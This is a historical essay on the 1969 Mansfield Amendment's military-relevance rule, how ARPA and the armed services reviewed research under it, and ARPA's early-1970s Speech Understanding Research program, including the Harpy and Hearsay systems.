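# The Mansfield Amendment and military-relevance demands on US defense-funded AI research

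## How ARPA paid for AI research before 1969

The Mansfield Amendment was Section 203 of Public Law 91-121, a US defense act of November 1969. Named after Mike Mansfield of Montana, the Senate majority leader, it barred the Defense Department from paying for research without a "direct and apparent relationship" to a military function. It was a relevance test, a rule under which someone must show that a project serves the funder's mission before it receives money.

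The Mansfield Amendment matters to the history of artificial intelligence (AI) because the Defense Department was then the field's main funder in the United States. Most of the money came from one small office in the Pentagon, and much of it went to exploratory research, whose results and uses could not be specified when the funding started. According to many accounts of the field, the amendment ended this support. Judging those accounts requires knowing what the office funded before 1969 and on what terms.

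### The agency and its computing office

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) funds research for the Defense Department as a whole, separately from the programs of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Van Atta's *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery* traces its founding in 1958 to the reaction to the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite. It became DARPA in 1972, adding "Defense" to its name. ARPA had no laboratories of its own. A small staff of program managers, who chose projects and defended them to superiors, placed work with universities, companies and non-profit institutes, while the armed services' research offices handled the contracts. In the early 1960s the agency spent about $250 million a year, roughly half of it on defense against ballistic missiles.

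ARPA took on computing in June 1961 to solve an administrative problem. The Air Force no longer needed a large, expensive computer that was a backup for its SAGE air defense network, and its main software contractor, the System Development Corporation, was running short of work. The Pentagon's research directorate gave ARPA both the computer and the contractor, with a first budget of $5.8 million and an assignment to study command and control, or how commanders gather information, decide what to do and pass on orders.

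ARPA also commissioned a study that year from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit adviser to the Pentagon. Kita (2003) recounts in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* that the study group thought people commonly overrated what computers could do for commanders at the time. Its list of promising research nevertheless included basic work on pattern perception, problem solving, learning and decision making. These were AI topics, so AI had a place in ARPA's plans before the agency had hired anyone to run the program.

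ARPA hired J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had studied hearing, worked on air defense displays at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and then moved to the consulting firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman. He arrived in October 1962, and his office soon took the name Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), which it kept until 1986. Licklider left in July 1964. Ivan Sutherland, a young specialist in computer graphics, then ran the office until June 1966, and Robert Taylor, a manager from the space agency NASA, ran it until March 1969, according to SNAC's *United States. Department of Defense. Information Processing Techniques Office*, an entry in a directory of archives. Taylor had left by the time Congress passed the amendment, so his successor, Lawrence Roberts, had to deal with it.

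### Licklider's case for AI

Licklider's argument for spending defense money on AI started from how he spent his own working day. In *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (Aspray and Norberg, 1988), he said he had recorded how he used his time and found that most of what he took for thinking was preparing to think. He and a colleague once could make no sense of a stack of graphs until they spread about a hundred sheets on a floor and looked down from a mezzanine, where the pattern was obvious. A computer could do much of this preparation, but only if a person could work with it directly, asking a question and getting an answer, instead of submitting a job and waiting in line for the result.

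On this view, military commanders had the same difficulty, with more data and less time. To share their work, rather than just retrieve and plot data, a machine would need some of the abilities that AI researchers were trying to produce. In "Artificial Intelligence, Military Intelligence, and Command and Control", a paper written for a congress in November 1962, Licklider argued that AI was a key to advanced command and control systems and therefore central to ARPA's mission.

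He seems to have believed this, though he later conceded that he had run an interactive computing program, and that people in command and control did not accept that their work depended on it. His director at ARPA, Jack Ruina, thought most proposals for military uses of large computers were foolish and was glad to leave the office to him. Outside computing, Ruina described a particle beam program as an ideal ARPA project, even though he expected no practical results from it.

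Doubts about relevance came up. An official in the Secretary of Defense's office had a junior colleague draft a letter expressing disbelief in the value of Licklider's research. The colleague, who disliked the task, went to see Licklider first, and the two agreed to forget about it. Licklider told Aspray and Norberg that he never heard about it again.

Kita points out a gap in this argument. Of the first nine organizations that IPTO funded in 1963, eight had projects related to time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once by switching rapidly among them. The 1961 study had never mentioned time-sharing, and the systems of the day could not support the graphic displays that command and control required. Licklider defended the choice on grounds of cost, yet he had written in 1962 that cost mattered less in critical military systems. According to Kita, Licklider was pursuing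 his older idea of a network of "thinking centers" open to many users. The link between AI and defense was also plausible but indirect. It depended on several steps, each of which a skeptic could dispute, so it was bound to run into trouble under a law that required a direct and apparent relationship.

### Large contracts to a few centers

Licklider looked for the best academic computing groups by asking many people whom they rated highly and bringing about twenty researchers together for open-ended discussions. He wanted three or four major contracts and a larger number of small ones. The System Development Corporation's annual funding fell from about $6 million to roughly a third of that by 1964, while the office's total budget rose from $9 million in fiscal 1963 to $14 million in fiscal 1965. The 1963 budget was under 4 percent of ARPA's spending.

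MIT received the first large contract. AI research there had begun in the late 1950s, when two young mathematicians, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, obtained a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine from a military-funded laboratory in exchange for supervising graduate students. The new contract paid for Project MAC, which included the AI group and which DARPA now describes as the first large-scale experiment in personal computing. According to the National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999), Project MAC spent roughly one third of its $2.3 million annual budget, or about $770,000, on AI, with few specific objectives.

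ARPA went on to fund three more centers. At the Carnegie Institute of Technology, later Carnegie Mellon University, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had been writing programs that proved theorems and solved puzzles, mostly with modest Air Force and Navy funding. Newell said in 1984 that support on ARPA's scale "had not been in our wildest imaginings". McCarthy moved to Stanford and founded an AI laboratory there, and a larger allocation in 1965 let it improve its computers and start five team projects. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organization, opened its AI center in 1966 under Charles Rosen. From the start, SRI described its goal in military-sounding terms, as building machines that could gather and transmit information in a hostile environment, and the work soon focused on a mobile robot named Shakey.

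ARPA funded AI research on loose terms. Edward Feigenbaum, who moved his ARPA project from Berkeley to Stanford in 1965, said in *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum* (Aspray 1989) that his proposals were "short statements of what we thought was important to do", with a rough account of how. IPTO officials might comment on a draft and help shape it for ARPA's front office, but the researchers supplied all the technical content. If he decided halfway through a year that machine learning had become the most interesting problem, he could work on it even if the proposal had never mentioned it. Renewal was mostly routine, provided that the head of IPTO knew what the group was doing. Feigenbaum's project, DENDRAL, worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory data and became the ancestor of the programs later known as expert systems. When he wanted independence from McCarthy's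 laboratory, Taylor split the money into two contracts.

Fikes and Garvey (2020), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, judge that the leading laboratories could work for the first 10 to 15 years "essentially unfettered by immediate applications". Their wording closely follows the National Research Council's from two decades earlier, so it adds little independent evidence, but Feigenbaum's testimony as an insider supports their judgment.

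Licklider imposed conditions on the research he funded, although later critics of the amendment tend to describe the 1960s as wholly free. He told MIT that its program must contain AI, time-sharing and interactive graphics, and he wanted a summer study with people from across the industry. When Douglas Engelbart at SRI proposed to build an interactive workstation around a small local computer, Licklider had him connect a display to the System Development Corporation's time-shared machine in Santa Monica instead. Engelbart judged the first year very unproductive as a result.

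Some of the paperwork required in later years already existed. Licklider told Aspray and Norberg that he practically wrote some proposals himself because he could not get researchers to understand that they had to include milestones, which are dated intermediate results on which continued funding may depend. He gave no reason for the requirement and advised against asking. Milestones seem not to have been enforced in the 1960s. IPTO wrote down intermediate goals for the Pentagon's benefit, but no account from the laboratories in these years describes a group losing money for missing one.

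Only a small circle of researchers had this freedom. Feigenbaum admitted that those outside it saw an "in" group of people who had studied with the right professors, and an "out" group. Licklider avoided funding his former employer, but he returned to MIT and from 1967 directed Project MAC, which he had funded while at ARPA.

### Research and exploratory development

The Pentagon sorts its research and development spending into numbered categories. Category 6.1, "research", covers work meant to increase knowledge, which in the 1960s included basic and some applied research. Category 6.2, "exploratory development", covers early work on solutions to military problems, before anyone designs a particular system. Advanced development (6.3) and engineering development (6.4) follow. ARPA's budget consisted entirely of 6.1 and 6.2 money.

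The names can be confusing because "exploratory development" (6.2) is the more practical of ARPA's two categories, while exploratory research in the ordinary sense fits better under 6.1. A program manager can defend a 6.1 project by the quality of the science and the general importance of the field, but has to say which military problem a 6.2 project might help solve.

In the early 1960s ARPA did not always require a stated military purpose for the research it funded. Its materials science program gave twelve universities a total of about $18 million a year, and the program's official objective never mentioned a military requirement. AI research benefited from the same attitude. Congress could still limit such spending without passing a special law. In 1961 ARPA began a small program of research on clouds and weather control. The next year the House Appropriations Committee cut the $2 million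 requested for it, arguing that fourteen federal agencies were already studying the weather, and the Pentagon's research director did not fight the cut.

### What other funders could offer

The obvious alternative to ARPA was the National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency that pays for university research. During the 1950s and 1960s it had no directorate for computer science and made few grants for computing research, although it did help universities buy computing facilities, according to the historian Thomas Haigh's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* in Communications of the ACM. Feigenbaum remembered typical NSF grants of $25,000 to $35,000 a year, with $50,000 to $75,000 as the most anyone could expect. The AI share of Project MAC was at least ten times the top of that range. An NSF grant of this size paid for one research scientist, one student and part of a professor's salary.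 It suited pencil-and-paper theoretical work and could help researchers prepare a larger proposal to ARPA, but it could not support a laboratory that built big experimental programs.

Unlike ARPA, NSF sent proposals to other scientists for review. This system suited AI poorly because computer scientists did not yet agree on what good work looked like. Feigenbaum, who served on an NSF advisory board, recalled some reviewers rating a proposal excellent and others rating the same one terrible, so that averages clustered around three on a scale from one to five. In established disciplines, successful proposals scored near the top. Peer review protects researchers from the whims of a single official, but in a young and divided field it can also favor proposals that no reviewer strongly dislikes.

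Other agencies filled some of the gap. The Office of Naval Research had long supported computing, and its program officer Marvin Denicoff was willing to fund AI, but only in small amounts. Licklider said that most of the other agencies were afraid to fund it because they could not have defended doing so. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for a medical time-sharing system at Stanford from about 1966 and later became a larger supporter of Feigenbaum's work than ARPA. NIH also relied on peer review, and each renewal took him about half a year. His case shows that a researcher with a medical or chemical application could find large-scale civilian funding. A laboratory working on general problem solving or robot vision had no obvious second funder.

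### Why the arrangement was exposed

Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that AI depended heavily on the choices of government agencies because a handful of well-connected laboratories did most of the work, they needed large and expensive computers, and for decades the field produced few commercial products that might have attracted other sponsors. Industry was involved at first, when researchers from Bell Laboratories and IBM helped organize the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name. The Rockefeller Foundation contributed $7,500 to the workshop. But IBM's interest cooled, and around 1960 an internal company report strongly opposed broad support for AI.

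ARPA's generosity may have deepened the field's dependence on it. Licklider thought his budget gave others a reason to say that the Office of Naval Research needed no more money for computing. The field had also seen government sponsors lose confidence in machine translation, the use of computers to translate between languages, which had been an early favorite of the military. In 1966 a scientific panel sponsored by the Defense Department, NSF and the CIA issued a damning report on its progress, and American funding dried up without any law requiring military relevance.

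### The usual story

The usual account is that ARPA gave AI researchers wide freedom until the Mansfield Amendment. *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980* (Skinner, 2012) calls the 1960s the field's Belle Epoque, when ARPA gave researchers free rein. A later chapter groups the amendment with the "Heilmeier Era" as a crisis in research funding. The era is named after the director who pressed DARPA's AI laboratories for applications in the mid-1970s. Feigenbaum told Aspray that ARPA was "Eden" before the amendment, which he said began its bureaucratization. Popular histories add that a first "AI winter", a collapse of funding and confidence, followed from about 1974 to 1980.

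The accounts disagree on important points. Feigenbaum also called the amendment "only one tiny little nail" among the many that came afterwards. Fikes and Garvey place DARPA's turn toward mission-oriented work in the late 1970s and 1980s and associate it with an increase in AI funding. Haigh doubts that there was a general AI winter in the 1970s. His column dates the legislation to 1973, four years too late.

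The strong form of the claim is that Section 203 forced ARPA to withdraw money from exploratory AI research and so helped cause an AI winter. This is true only if the law applied to ARPA's AI contracts and their funding fell as a result.

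## Section 203: the 1969 law and the project review that followed

### The clause

Section 203 was one sentence in *Public Law 91-121* (U.S. Congress, 1969), the act that authorized the Pentagon's purchases and research for fiscal 1970 (July 1969 to June 1970). It barred the use of "the funds authorized to be appropriated by this Act" for any research project or study unless the work had "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The act became law on November 19, 1969.

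The wording was strict. A project's relationship to a military function had to be direct, so work that might some day help the armed forces would not qualify. The relationship also had to be apparent, presumably to someone outside the field, and the function had to be specific, so a general contribution to national strength would not count. But Congress defined none of these terms and left the Pentagon to interpret them. The rule also applied only to money authorized by this act, which covered a single year's budget.

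Section 203 named no agency or field of science. It applied to ARPA because ARPA's money came from the $450.2 million that the act authorized for the defense agencies, out of about $7.2 billion for all military research and development. The section was one of several attempts by Congress that year to control the Pentagon more closely. The same act also ordered a study of defense contractors' profits, limited salaries at federal contract research centers and restricted the transport and testing of chemical and biological weapons.

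In early November 1969, Mansfield's name was not yet firmly attached to Section 203. The Harvard Crimson's *Bill in Congress Could Cut Back Research Grants* (1969), a report in the student newspaper, called it the "Fulbright Amendment" and credited Senator J. William Fulbright of Arkansas with introducing it. The report said the bill could end most Defense Department grants at Harvard but probably would not.

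### What Mansfield wanted

Mansfield thought that civilian agencies, above all NSF, should pay for general science. *Congress Requires Relevance for DOD Research*, a February 1970 news article in Physics Today, describes his reasoning. According to NSF figures he quoted, the Pentagon would spend $311 million in fiscal 1970 on the kind of basic research that universities do, and NSF would spend $277 million. He thought that university scientists should not have to rely on the military for as much money as they received from NSF, and that the military should fund only research that a "prudent and reasonable man" would connect with its known requirements.

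Mansfield proposed that by the end of fiscal 1971, Pentagon funding of academic research should be no more than 25 percent of NSF's. If NSF's budget had stayed the same, this would have left about $69 million in Pentagon funding, a cut of more than three quarters. He did not promise that anyone would replace the money. The President and Congress could raise NSF's budget to keep total support level, or they could let the total fall, which he said "would not be a national calamity". The plan's weak point for AI was that NSF's usual grants were far too small to support a laboratory on the scale ARPA had paid for.

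Mansfield expected the Comptroller General, who headed Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to enforce the law by demanding a written explanation of why the Pentagon needed each project.

Scientists disagreed about the law. Some feared that if they now described their work as militarily relevant, they would have to defend themselves to militant students who had heard them call it pure research. Others were glad to see less military influence on universities.

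### The Pentagon's objections

The Pentagon first responded that Section 203 changed nothing. The office of John S. Foster Jr., its research director, told Fulbright in reply to an inquiry that the department had long supported only relevant research. It had recently dropped high-energy physics on those grounds, and Foster did not expect any new type of review. Mansfield was angry and said that Congress "does not attempt to enact futile gestures". Deputy Secretary of Defense David Packard then assured him that the Pentagon would comply.

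Packard also asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider examining the marginal projects. The Academy declined, at least until the Pentagon had acted on its own, because it did not want to judge projects by military relevance instead of scientific merit. The officials who had funded the research therefore had to review it themselves.

On December 4 Foster sent Mansfield a longer defense. He argued that a department with a mission needs some basic research of its own and must support fields it depends on when other funders neglect them, such as some areas of mathematics and computer science. He said the Pentagon's research offices kept in continuous contact with scientists, so they could apply results quickly and change a program's goals. In his view, NSF would have to join military briefings, program reviews and laboratory visits to do the same job, or it would be "an unnecessary and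 ineffective middleman". Foster also disputed Mansfield's figures, because the Pentagon's total included a good deal of applied research, much of it classified.

Donald MacArthur, one of Foster's deputies, told Physics Today that it was very hard to connect a project with a specific military function in one step, "but I could show it in three steps". Much of the review that followed depended on how many steps the law allowed.

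MacArthur also expected Section 203 to remove less money than the separate cut of 13 to 15 percent that the Pentagon already had to make in its fiscal 1970 budget for basic and applied research. A laboratory that lost Pentagon support in 1970 therefore did not necessarily lose it because of the amendment. In Congress, Emilio Daddario of Connecticut worried about the pace and wanted the Pentagon to concentrate on the fiscal 1971 budget and to transfer projects to other agencies over several years if necessary.

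### A review without common criteria

Packard ordered the review on December 2, 1969. For every new or continuing project, the project manager had to write a relevance statement describing the work, its purpose and its direct and apparent relationship to one or more military functions. Projects without such a relationship had to end. On December 29 Foster told the services to cover all basic research and exploratory development, in the military's own laboratories and under contract, and to explain each item in layman's terms. He acknowledged that nobody had yet established detailed criteria for applying the law.

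In April 1970 Mansfield asked the Comptroller General to examine how the Pentagon had carried out the law, and GAO reported on June 23 in *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*. An official in Foster's office had told the auditors that he thought there should be no specific criteria. Each service therefore interpreted the law for itself, and Foster's staff, which was too small to review everything, made only spot checks. The Pentagon had no opportunity to comment formally on GAO's findings, so they represent only the auditors' view, although much of the evidence comes from the services' own records.

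The Army Research Office in Durham, North Carolina, which managed university research in mathematics and the physical sciences, took the law fairly literally. It decided that someone must be able to explain a project's relationship to a military function to a layman, and that a military function meant something like surveillance, night vision, mobility or logistics. Research likely to improve equipment for such purposes would qualify. The office rejected 78 of its 487 active projects. Fifty of them were using only earlier years' money and would end when it ran out. Army headquarters reinstated 14 of the other 28, and officials there told GAO that Durham had been too strict. The other Army offices, which together had nearly 1,100 projects, reported no irrelevant ones.

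The Navy used a more elaborate procedure, in which six officials at the Office of Naval Research reviewed each project in turn and each could overrule the one before. They could also decide that a project would comply if its title or stated objectives were revised. Scientific officers who worked with the projects made up the first two levels, and they rejected few. They rejected five of 200 projects in general physics, but the total was 47 by the end of the process. They passed all 31 projects in astronomy and astrophysics, but the Chief of Naval Research rejected 13 of them. He told GAO that higher officials apparently had less enthusiasm for the projects than the people directly involved. He said that naval relevance was a continuum, and that he had rejected the physics projects that seemed to him several steps away from direct naval needs.

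The Air Force began with 13 panels, and any one member could reject a project. The panels rejected 82. Senior officers raised the number to 95, and a special committee raised it to 202. The Deputy for Laboratories, a civilian official in the Air Force secretary's office, then reversed about 42 percent of the rejections. He reinstated 73 of 88 astronomy projects because, he said, committee members from other sciences had not understood how the Air Force might use astronomy in communications and surveillance. The first panel had accepted most of the 27 nuclear physics projects, but the Deputy and the head of the Air Force's research office decided that the program did not serve specific Air Force functions and kept only one. The Air Force had spent about $12 million on the other 26.

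### What the services rejected

The numbers that GAO gathered from each organization were as follows.

| Organization | Basic research projects reviewed | Projects rejected | Share rejected | Fiscal 1970 money in rejected projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 | 4.1% | $0.4 million |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 | 8.8% | $4.6 million |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 | 8.0% | $3.9 million |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 | 0% | none |
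| ARPA | 403 | 0 | 0% | none |
| All | about 6,600 | 434 | 6.5% | $8.8 million |

Of the 434 rejected projects, 220 involved fiscal 1970 money. The $8.8 million was about 2 percent of the $379 million available for basic research that year. Most of it had already gone to the projects or paid for work in the military's own laboratories, so the Pentagon canceled $2.2 million of planned spending. In exploratory development, the more practical of the two categories, the Air Force rejected 13 projects worth $58,000 and the other services rejected none.

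GAO warned that one year's funding understated the law's effect. The services usually paid for research in installments, and some of the projects had lasted more than ten years. The Air Force had already spent nearly $19 million on 72 projects that involved $3.9 million in fiscal 1970, and many would probably have continued without the law. In April 1970 the Navy decided to close its programs in fundamental physics and elementary particle physics, although it moved some of the contracts elsewhere. Even so, the direct losses were far smaller than the cut of more than three quarters that Mansfield had suggested for academic research.

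Reviewers usually rejected a project because a civilian agency was responsible for the subject or because the work was too far from any application. The Navy ended a 14-year study of diet and tooth decay, reasoning that most naval personnel did not serve long enough to benefit. The Air Force stopped paying for rabies vaccine research, which it considered a job for the National Institutes of Health. It also dropped a study of whistling swans in the Chesapeake Bay, although the researchers hoped to reduce collisions between swans and aircraft.

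The mathematics projects that the Army dropped are closer to the AI case, because the Army had chosen them partly by the researchers' reputations, as IPTO chose its laboratories. The Army had supported research on Riemann spaces, an abstract topic in geometry, for 15 years at a total cost of about $343,000. GAO concluded that the investigator's reputation had been the main reason, and found no sign that anyone had considered the Army's needs in eight renewals. The Army had also consulted its laboratories eight times about a project in algebraic topology, and none ever indicated that the work was significant to the Army. These cases count against Foster's claim that military funding kept research in close touch with military needs.

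Some AI research might have failed under the same standards. The Navy rejected a 14-year study meant to provide background on learning, motivation and problem solving, partly because it used rats and primates instead of people. Programs that proved theorems or solved puzzles also had little direct connection to naval tasks.

### ARPA's review

ARPA's review was lighter than those of the services. Its program managers received instructions orally. A relevance statement was to describe the work, its broad problem area, and its specific potential military application. The director required at least one such application for each project. Officials told GAO they saw no need for a list of military functions, because a clear account of the work and its purpose would make the function apparent. GAO disagreed because both Packard's order and the law seemed to require managers to name a specific function.

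The director first asked the heads of ARPA's eight programs for lists of projects, which he and his deputy checked for consistency. As head of IPTO, Lawrence Roberts would have been one of the eight. Project managers and program heads wrote the statements together, sometimes with help from the contractor's staff. A special assistant to the deputy director supervised the work, and the director and his deputy read a sample of the results. They required statements even for active projects that needed no fiscal 1970 money.

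All 403 of ARPA's research projects passed, including IPTO's AI contracts. This is not surprising, because the people who had chosen the projects also prepared the case for them, and there were few later reviewers who might disagree. At the Navy, too, the officials closest to the research rejected very few projects, and most rejections came from higher up.

ARPA's director gave the House Armed Services Committee another explanation. He said that when he and his deputy took over, they wanted the agency to concentrate on highly significant military research, so they reviewed every project in late 1967 and early 1968. They told office directors to reorient work toward defense if it would not make a real military difference. Section 203 repeated a rule that ARPA was already using to select projects. The new requirement was to record the specific relevance of each project, "down to the work level".

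His account would explain the absence of rejections, but he had an interest in telling Congress that his agency had complied in advance, and GAO did not check the earlier review. It is also unclear how much the reorientation affected IPTO. Feigenbaum, who ran an ARPA project at Stanford throughout those years, remembered the period before the amendment as Eden. Either the earlier review made few demands on his group or IPTO's officials handled them for the group.

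In January 1970 the director made the paperwork permanent by requiring every request for a new or extended project to include a section titled "Relevance to the DOD/ARPA function and mission". The section had to describe the project clearly and explain its relationship to a specific military function. The agency had rejected nothing, but this requirement was probably the most lasting effect of Section 203 inside ARPA.

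### A relevance statement in practice

GAO printed three of ARPA's relevance statements in full. The longest, "Computer Analysis and Modeling", covered a project in which behavioral scientists and computer experts at two universities were building software for social science. ARPA had provided about $4.1 million and planned to add $5.5 million. In a description that ARPA confirmed, the university mentioned no military use and gave the goal as a set of methods that would let a behavioral scientist call up data from many sources, organize it, run statistics on it, and build and test theories.

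According to ARPA's statement, the Defense Department operates many complex systems of people and machines and has to train and assign large numbers of men to more than 2,000 specialties. Its officials therefore need to predict the effects of a change in engineering or personnel policy before making it, and the project would supply underlying methods for such predictions.

The statement then gives military examples for each type of analysis. With better data handling, an officer could call up a map of harbors and enlarge one to see its depths. With methods for analyzing events over time, researchers could search ten years of reports on possible missile sites for patterns that might have predicted the Cuban missile crisis. Causal analysis might show why a few fighter pilots in the Korean War shot down many enemy planes while others shot down none. Computers could search the text of pilots'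 debriefings for the conditions in which aircraft were lost. Modeling could help plan an airdrop of safe-conduct passes within hours, design a command and control system, or choose new targets when no existing plan fitted the situation.

The statement contains all three parts that ARPA asked for, and a layman could follow its examples. But the relationship it describes is not very direct. The project would produce tools, other researchers would use them, and some of their studies might concern military problems, which is roughly MacArthur's three steps. The statement is not specific either, since it lists more than a dozen possible uses and commits the project to none. GAO objected that the project's main purpose was not research on military problems. In 1968 Congress had directed NSF to support computer methods for research and education in the sciences, so the work seemed to belong at NSF.

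Licklider's 1962 case for AI had the same form. If ARPA accepted this kind of argument for social science software in 1970, IPTO's program managers would have had little trouble writing a similar one for language understanding or robot vision. But GAO looked only at ARPA's behavioral sciences projects, so its report does not show what they wrote for the AI laboratories.

Two similar projects show most clearly how much the result depended on the reviewer. The Air Force had spent about $230,000 on a study of violent protest and social movements, which its sponsors thought would help planners foresee social change. It rejected the study as more relevant to the State Department. ARPA had spent $653,000 on a theory linking a nation's wealth, size and power to its likelihood of joining alliances and going to war. ARPA approved this project on the grounds that its forecasts would help military planners,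 some of whom had already been briefed on them. GAO thought that this project too might suit the State Department better. The briefings gave ARPA's project a somewhat stronger claim to military relevance, but probably not enough to explain why the two agencies reached opposite decisions under the same law.

Officials of the military services told GAO that "the proper phrases" could make nearly any research project relevant to a military mission, but that the real problem was deciding what degree of relevance the law required. Wording did not settle every case, since the services rejected 434 projects that presumably could also have been given suitable phrases. Good phrasing was enough only where the reviewer accepted a distant relationship to a military mission, as ARPA did by accepting a potential application.

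The remark also came from the services, not ARPA, so it is not direct evidence of whether ARPA's managers believed their own statements. Some may well have believed them, as Licklider had.

### Roberts's separate budget for AI

AI also became easier to scrutinize after Roberts took charge of IPTO in 1969 and set up a formal AI program with its own subprograms. According to the National Research Council, this gave AI its own line in the budget. Under Licklider, much of the AI money had been part of larger contracts such as Project MAC, where nobody had to defend it separately. Now IPTO had to report on AI and justify it by name to the Pentagon, the administration and Congress. Funding for the main laboratories did not shrink much, but ARPA asked researchers for more interim reports and more tangible results, and they felt constrained.

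The Council attributes this change to Roberts's promotion and treats the amendment as an outside event that reinforced it. The two would have worked together, because a separate budget line lets people ask what AI is for, and a relevance statement has to include the answer.

The Council overstates the requirement when it says that, after the amendment, Roberts and his successors had to justify AI by its "immediate utility" to the military mission. The law required a direct relationship, and ARPA asked its managers only for a potential application. Neither the law nor ARPA's instructions mentioned immediate use. Pressure for quick results came later, but Section 203 did not require them.

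### The softer law of 1970

In April 1970 the House Armed Services Committee called the strictly worded clause "fraught with danger" for research, and in May the House voted to drop it for fiscal 1971. Mansfield and others hoped to restore it in the Senate. Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203*, published in July, reports that the Pentagon had meanwhile gone further than the law required by applying the military-relevance test to some projects funded with money left over from earlier years.

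Congress compromised in Section 204 of *Public Law 91-441* (1970), which became law on October 7. It allowed the Defense Department to finance any research that the Secretary of Defense judged to have "a potential relationship" to a military function or operation. The 1969 law had required a direct and apparent relationship to a specific one. Because the test was now the Secretary's opinion, an auditor could no longer easily argue that a project failed it. The new clause was broader in one respect, since it covered money from "this or any other Act" and not only the act that contained it.

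Section 203 of the 1970 act is a different provision from Section 203 of the 1969 law. It covers research that defense companies carry out on their own initiative and partly charge to the government, and it applies the same "potential relationship" test to those costs. Section 205 preserves part of Mansfield's purpose in a nonbinding statement that the government should spend more on basic research and that a larger share of the support should go through NSF.

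The new wording made little practical difference to ARPA. Its managers had been asking for a potential military application since the first review, so the agency had in effect applied the 1970 standard for most of a year before Congress adopted it. The strict version lasted less than eleven months, and ARPA probably never enforced it as written.

### 1969, 1970 or 1973

The Mansfield Amendment became law on November 19, 1969, when the President approved Public Law 91-121. The National Research Council gives the same date. Some accounts date the amendment to 1970 because the act authorized money for fiscal 1970, and both GAO and the Council use that year in the act's title.

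The 1973 date, which Haigh uses in his column, has no such explanation. No statute from that year with a research relevance clause has come to light. The most likely place for one is U.S. Congress' *Public Law 93-155* (1973), the defense authorization act for fiscal 1974, which became law on November 16, 1973. Its long title covers weapons purchases, research and troop numbers but does not mention a relevance test. The long title of the 1969 act did not mention one either, so this omission is not conclusive. Any such clause in the 1973 act would at most have repeated or revised a four-year-old rule.

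The date affects the argument about AI because the 1969 law came about four years before the cuts that popular histories call the first AI winter. In those years ARPA approved all of its projects and Congress relaxed the rule. A 1973 law would have come shortly before the cuts, and after the agency was renamed DARPA in 1972.

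## Speech Understanding Research, 1971–1976: a program with a numerical target

In 1971, the year after Congress relaxed the relevance rule, ARPA began Speech Understanding Research, its most precisely specified AI program. The program had five years to produce a computer system that could follow connected speech, the way people ordinarily talk, and respond correctly. Lawrence Roberts, the head of IPTO, wanted such a system, and a group of researchers chose the numerical criteria for success, which the law did not require.

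Speech recognizers of the time required the speaker to pause after each word, and usually to record the vocabulary in advance so that the machine could match new sounds against the recordings. Connected speech is harder to recognize because words run together and their sounds change depending on the words around them. In 1969, J. R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories, where engineers had worked on speech recognition since the 1950s, published a letter attacking researchers who thought a machine could handle connected speech. According to the National Research Council, Roberts went ahead with the program against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee that Pierce chaired.

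### The study group's target

Roberts wanted, within three years, a system that could respond immediately to 10,000 English words spoken by anyone in noisy conditions. William Woods of Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), a member of the study group, described the request at a DARPA workshop in November 1975 (Science Applications, Inc., *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop*, 1975). After a couple of days, the experts replied that they could not do this but had a good chance with five years and more reasonable objectives.

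The group, whose members included Allen Newell and J. C. R. Licklider, published its report in 1971. Its main conditions were:

- a vocabulary of 1,000 words;
- connected speech from a limited number of people in a quiet room;
- a restricted subject, with an artificial grammar if necessary;
- semantic errors, in which the system misunderstands a sentence, in fewer than 10 percent of cases;
- about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech, which meant a few times slower than the speaker on a machine that could execute 100 million instructions a second;
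- a working system within five years.

Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to fund a second five-year program. The annual sum was almost four times what Project MAC had spent on AI. The main contractors were Carnegie Mellon, SRI, BBN, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the System Development Corporation. Several of the people who set the target, including Woods and Carnegie Mellon's Raj Reddy, then led work to meet it, so they had an interest in the program going ahead when they judged what was feasible.

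Smaller contracts also supported more basic work. Haskins Laboratories studied syllables, Sperry Univac studied stress and intonation, and the Speech Communications Research Laboratory compiled pronunciation rules. Frank Cooper of Haskins told the 1975 workshop that these specialists were there partly to help the system builders and partly to lay foundations for something beyond a feasibility test.

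### How Harpy and Hearsay-II worked

Experiments at the program's start showed why a speech recognizer needed to use vocabulary, grammar and meaning as well as sound. Researchers asked people to identify speech sounds from spectrograms, which are charts of the frequencies in a recording over time. The readers made errors about 25 percent of the time, even when they could list several possible answers. In another experiment, they could use a computer to look up words that fitted their partial descriptions, and could choose words that made sense together. They then identified 96 percent of the words, and most of their remaining mistakes were confusions between "a" and "the".

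Carnegie Mellon built a series of systems to learn how a computer could combine this knowledge. As Reddy explained in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, the group deliberately built throwaway intermediate systems because there were too many unknowns to design one ideal system from the start. Hearsay-I, demonstrated in June 1972, used knowledge of the subject to rule out interpretations. In recognizing spoken chess moves, for example, it rejected those that made no sense on the current board. Across a range of tasks, it got 69 percent of sentences wrong. Dragon, which James Baker demonstrated in April 1974, reduced the error rate to 51 percent but ran 5 to 10 times slower.

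Harpy combined features of both. Its builders compiled its knowledge in advance into a single network, which covered every sentence the grammar allowed, the ways of pronouncing each word, and the changes that occur where two words meet. Each path through the network was one way of saying one permitted sentence. When someone spoke, Harpy divided the signal into short segments and compared them with stored patterns of that person's speech sounds. It moved through the network from the beginning of the sentence to the end, scoring how well each path matched. At every step it kept the best path and those that scored nearly as well and dropped the rest, a method now known as beam search. It never went back to reconsider a path, which saved a great deal of computing.

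Harpy depended on a restricted grammar. Woods gave the workshop a simple example, a language for instructions to aircraft in which only a few phrases such as "climb to" and "descend" could occur at one point and a number or a few key words had to follow. With so few possibilities, a system can often identify a word from a poor match. But Harpy could not understand a sentence outside its grammar, however clearly someone spoke it.

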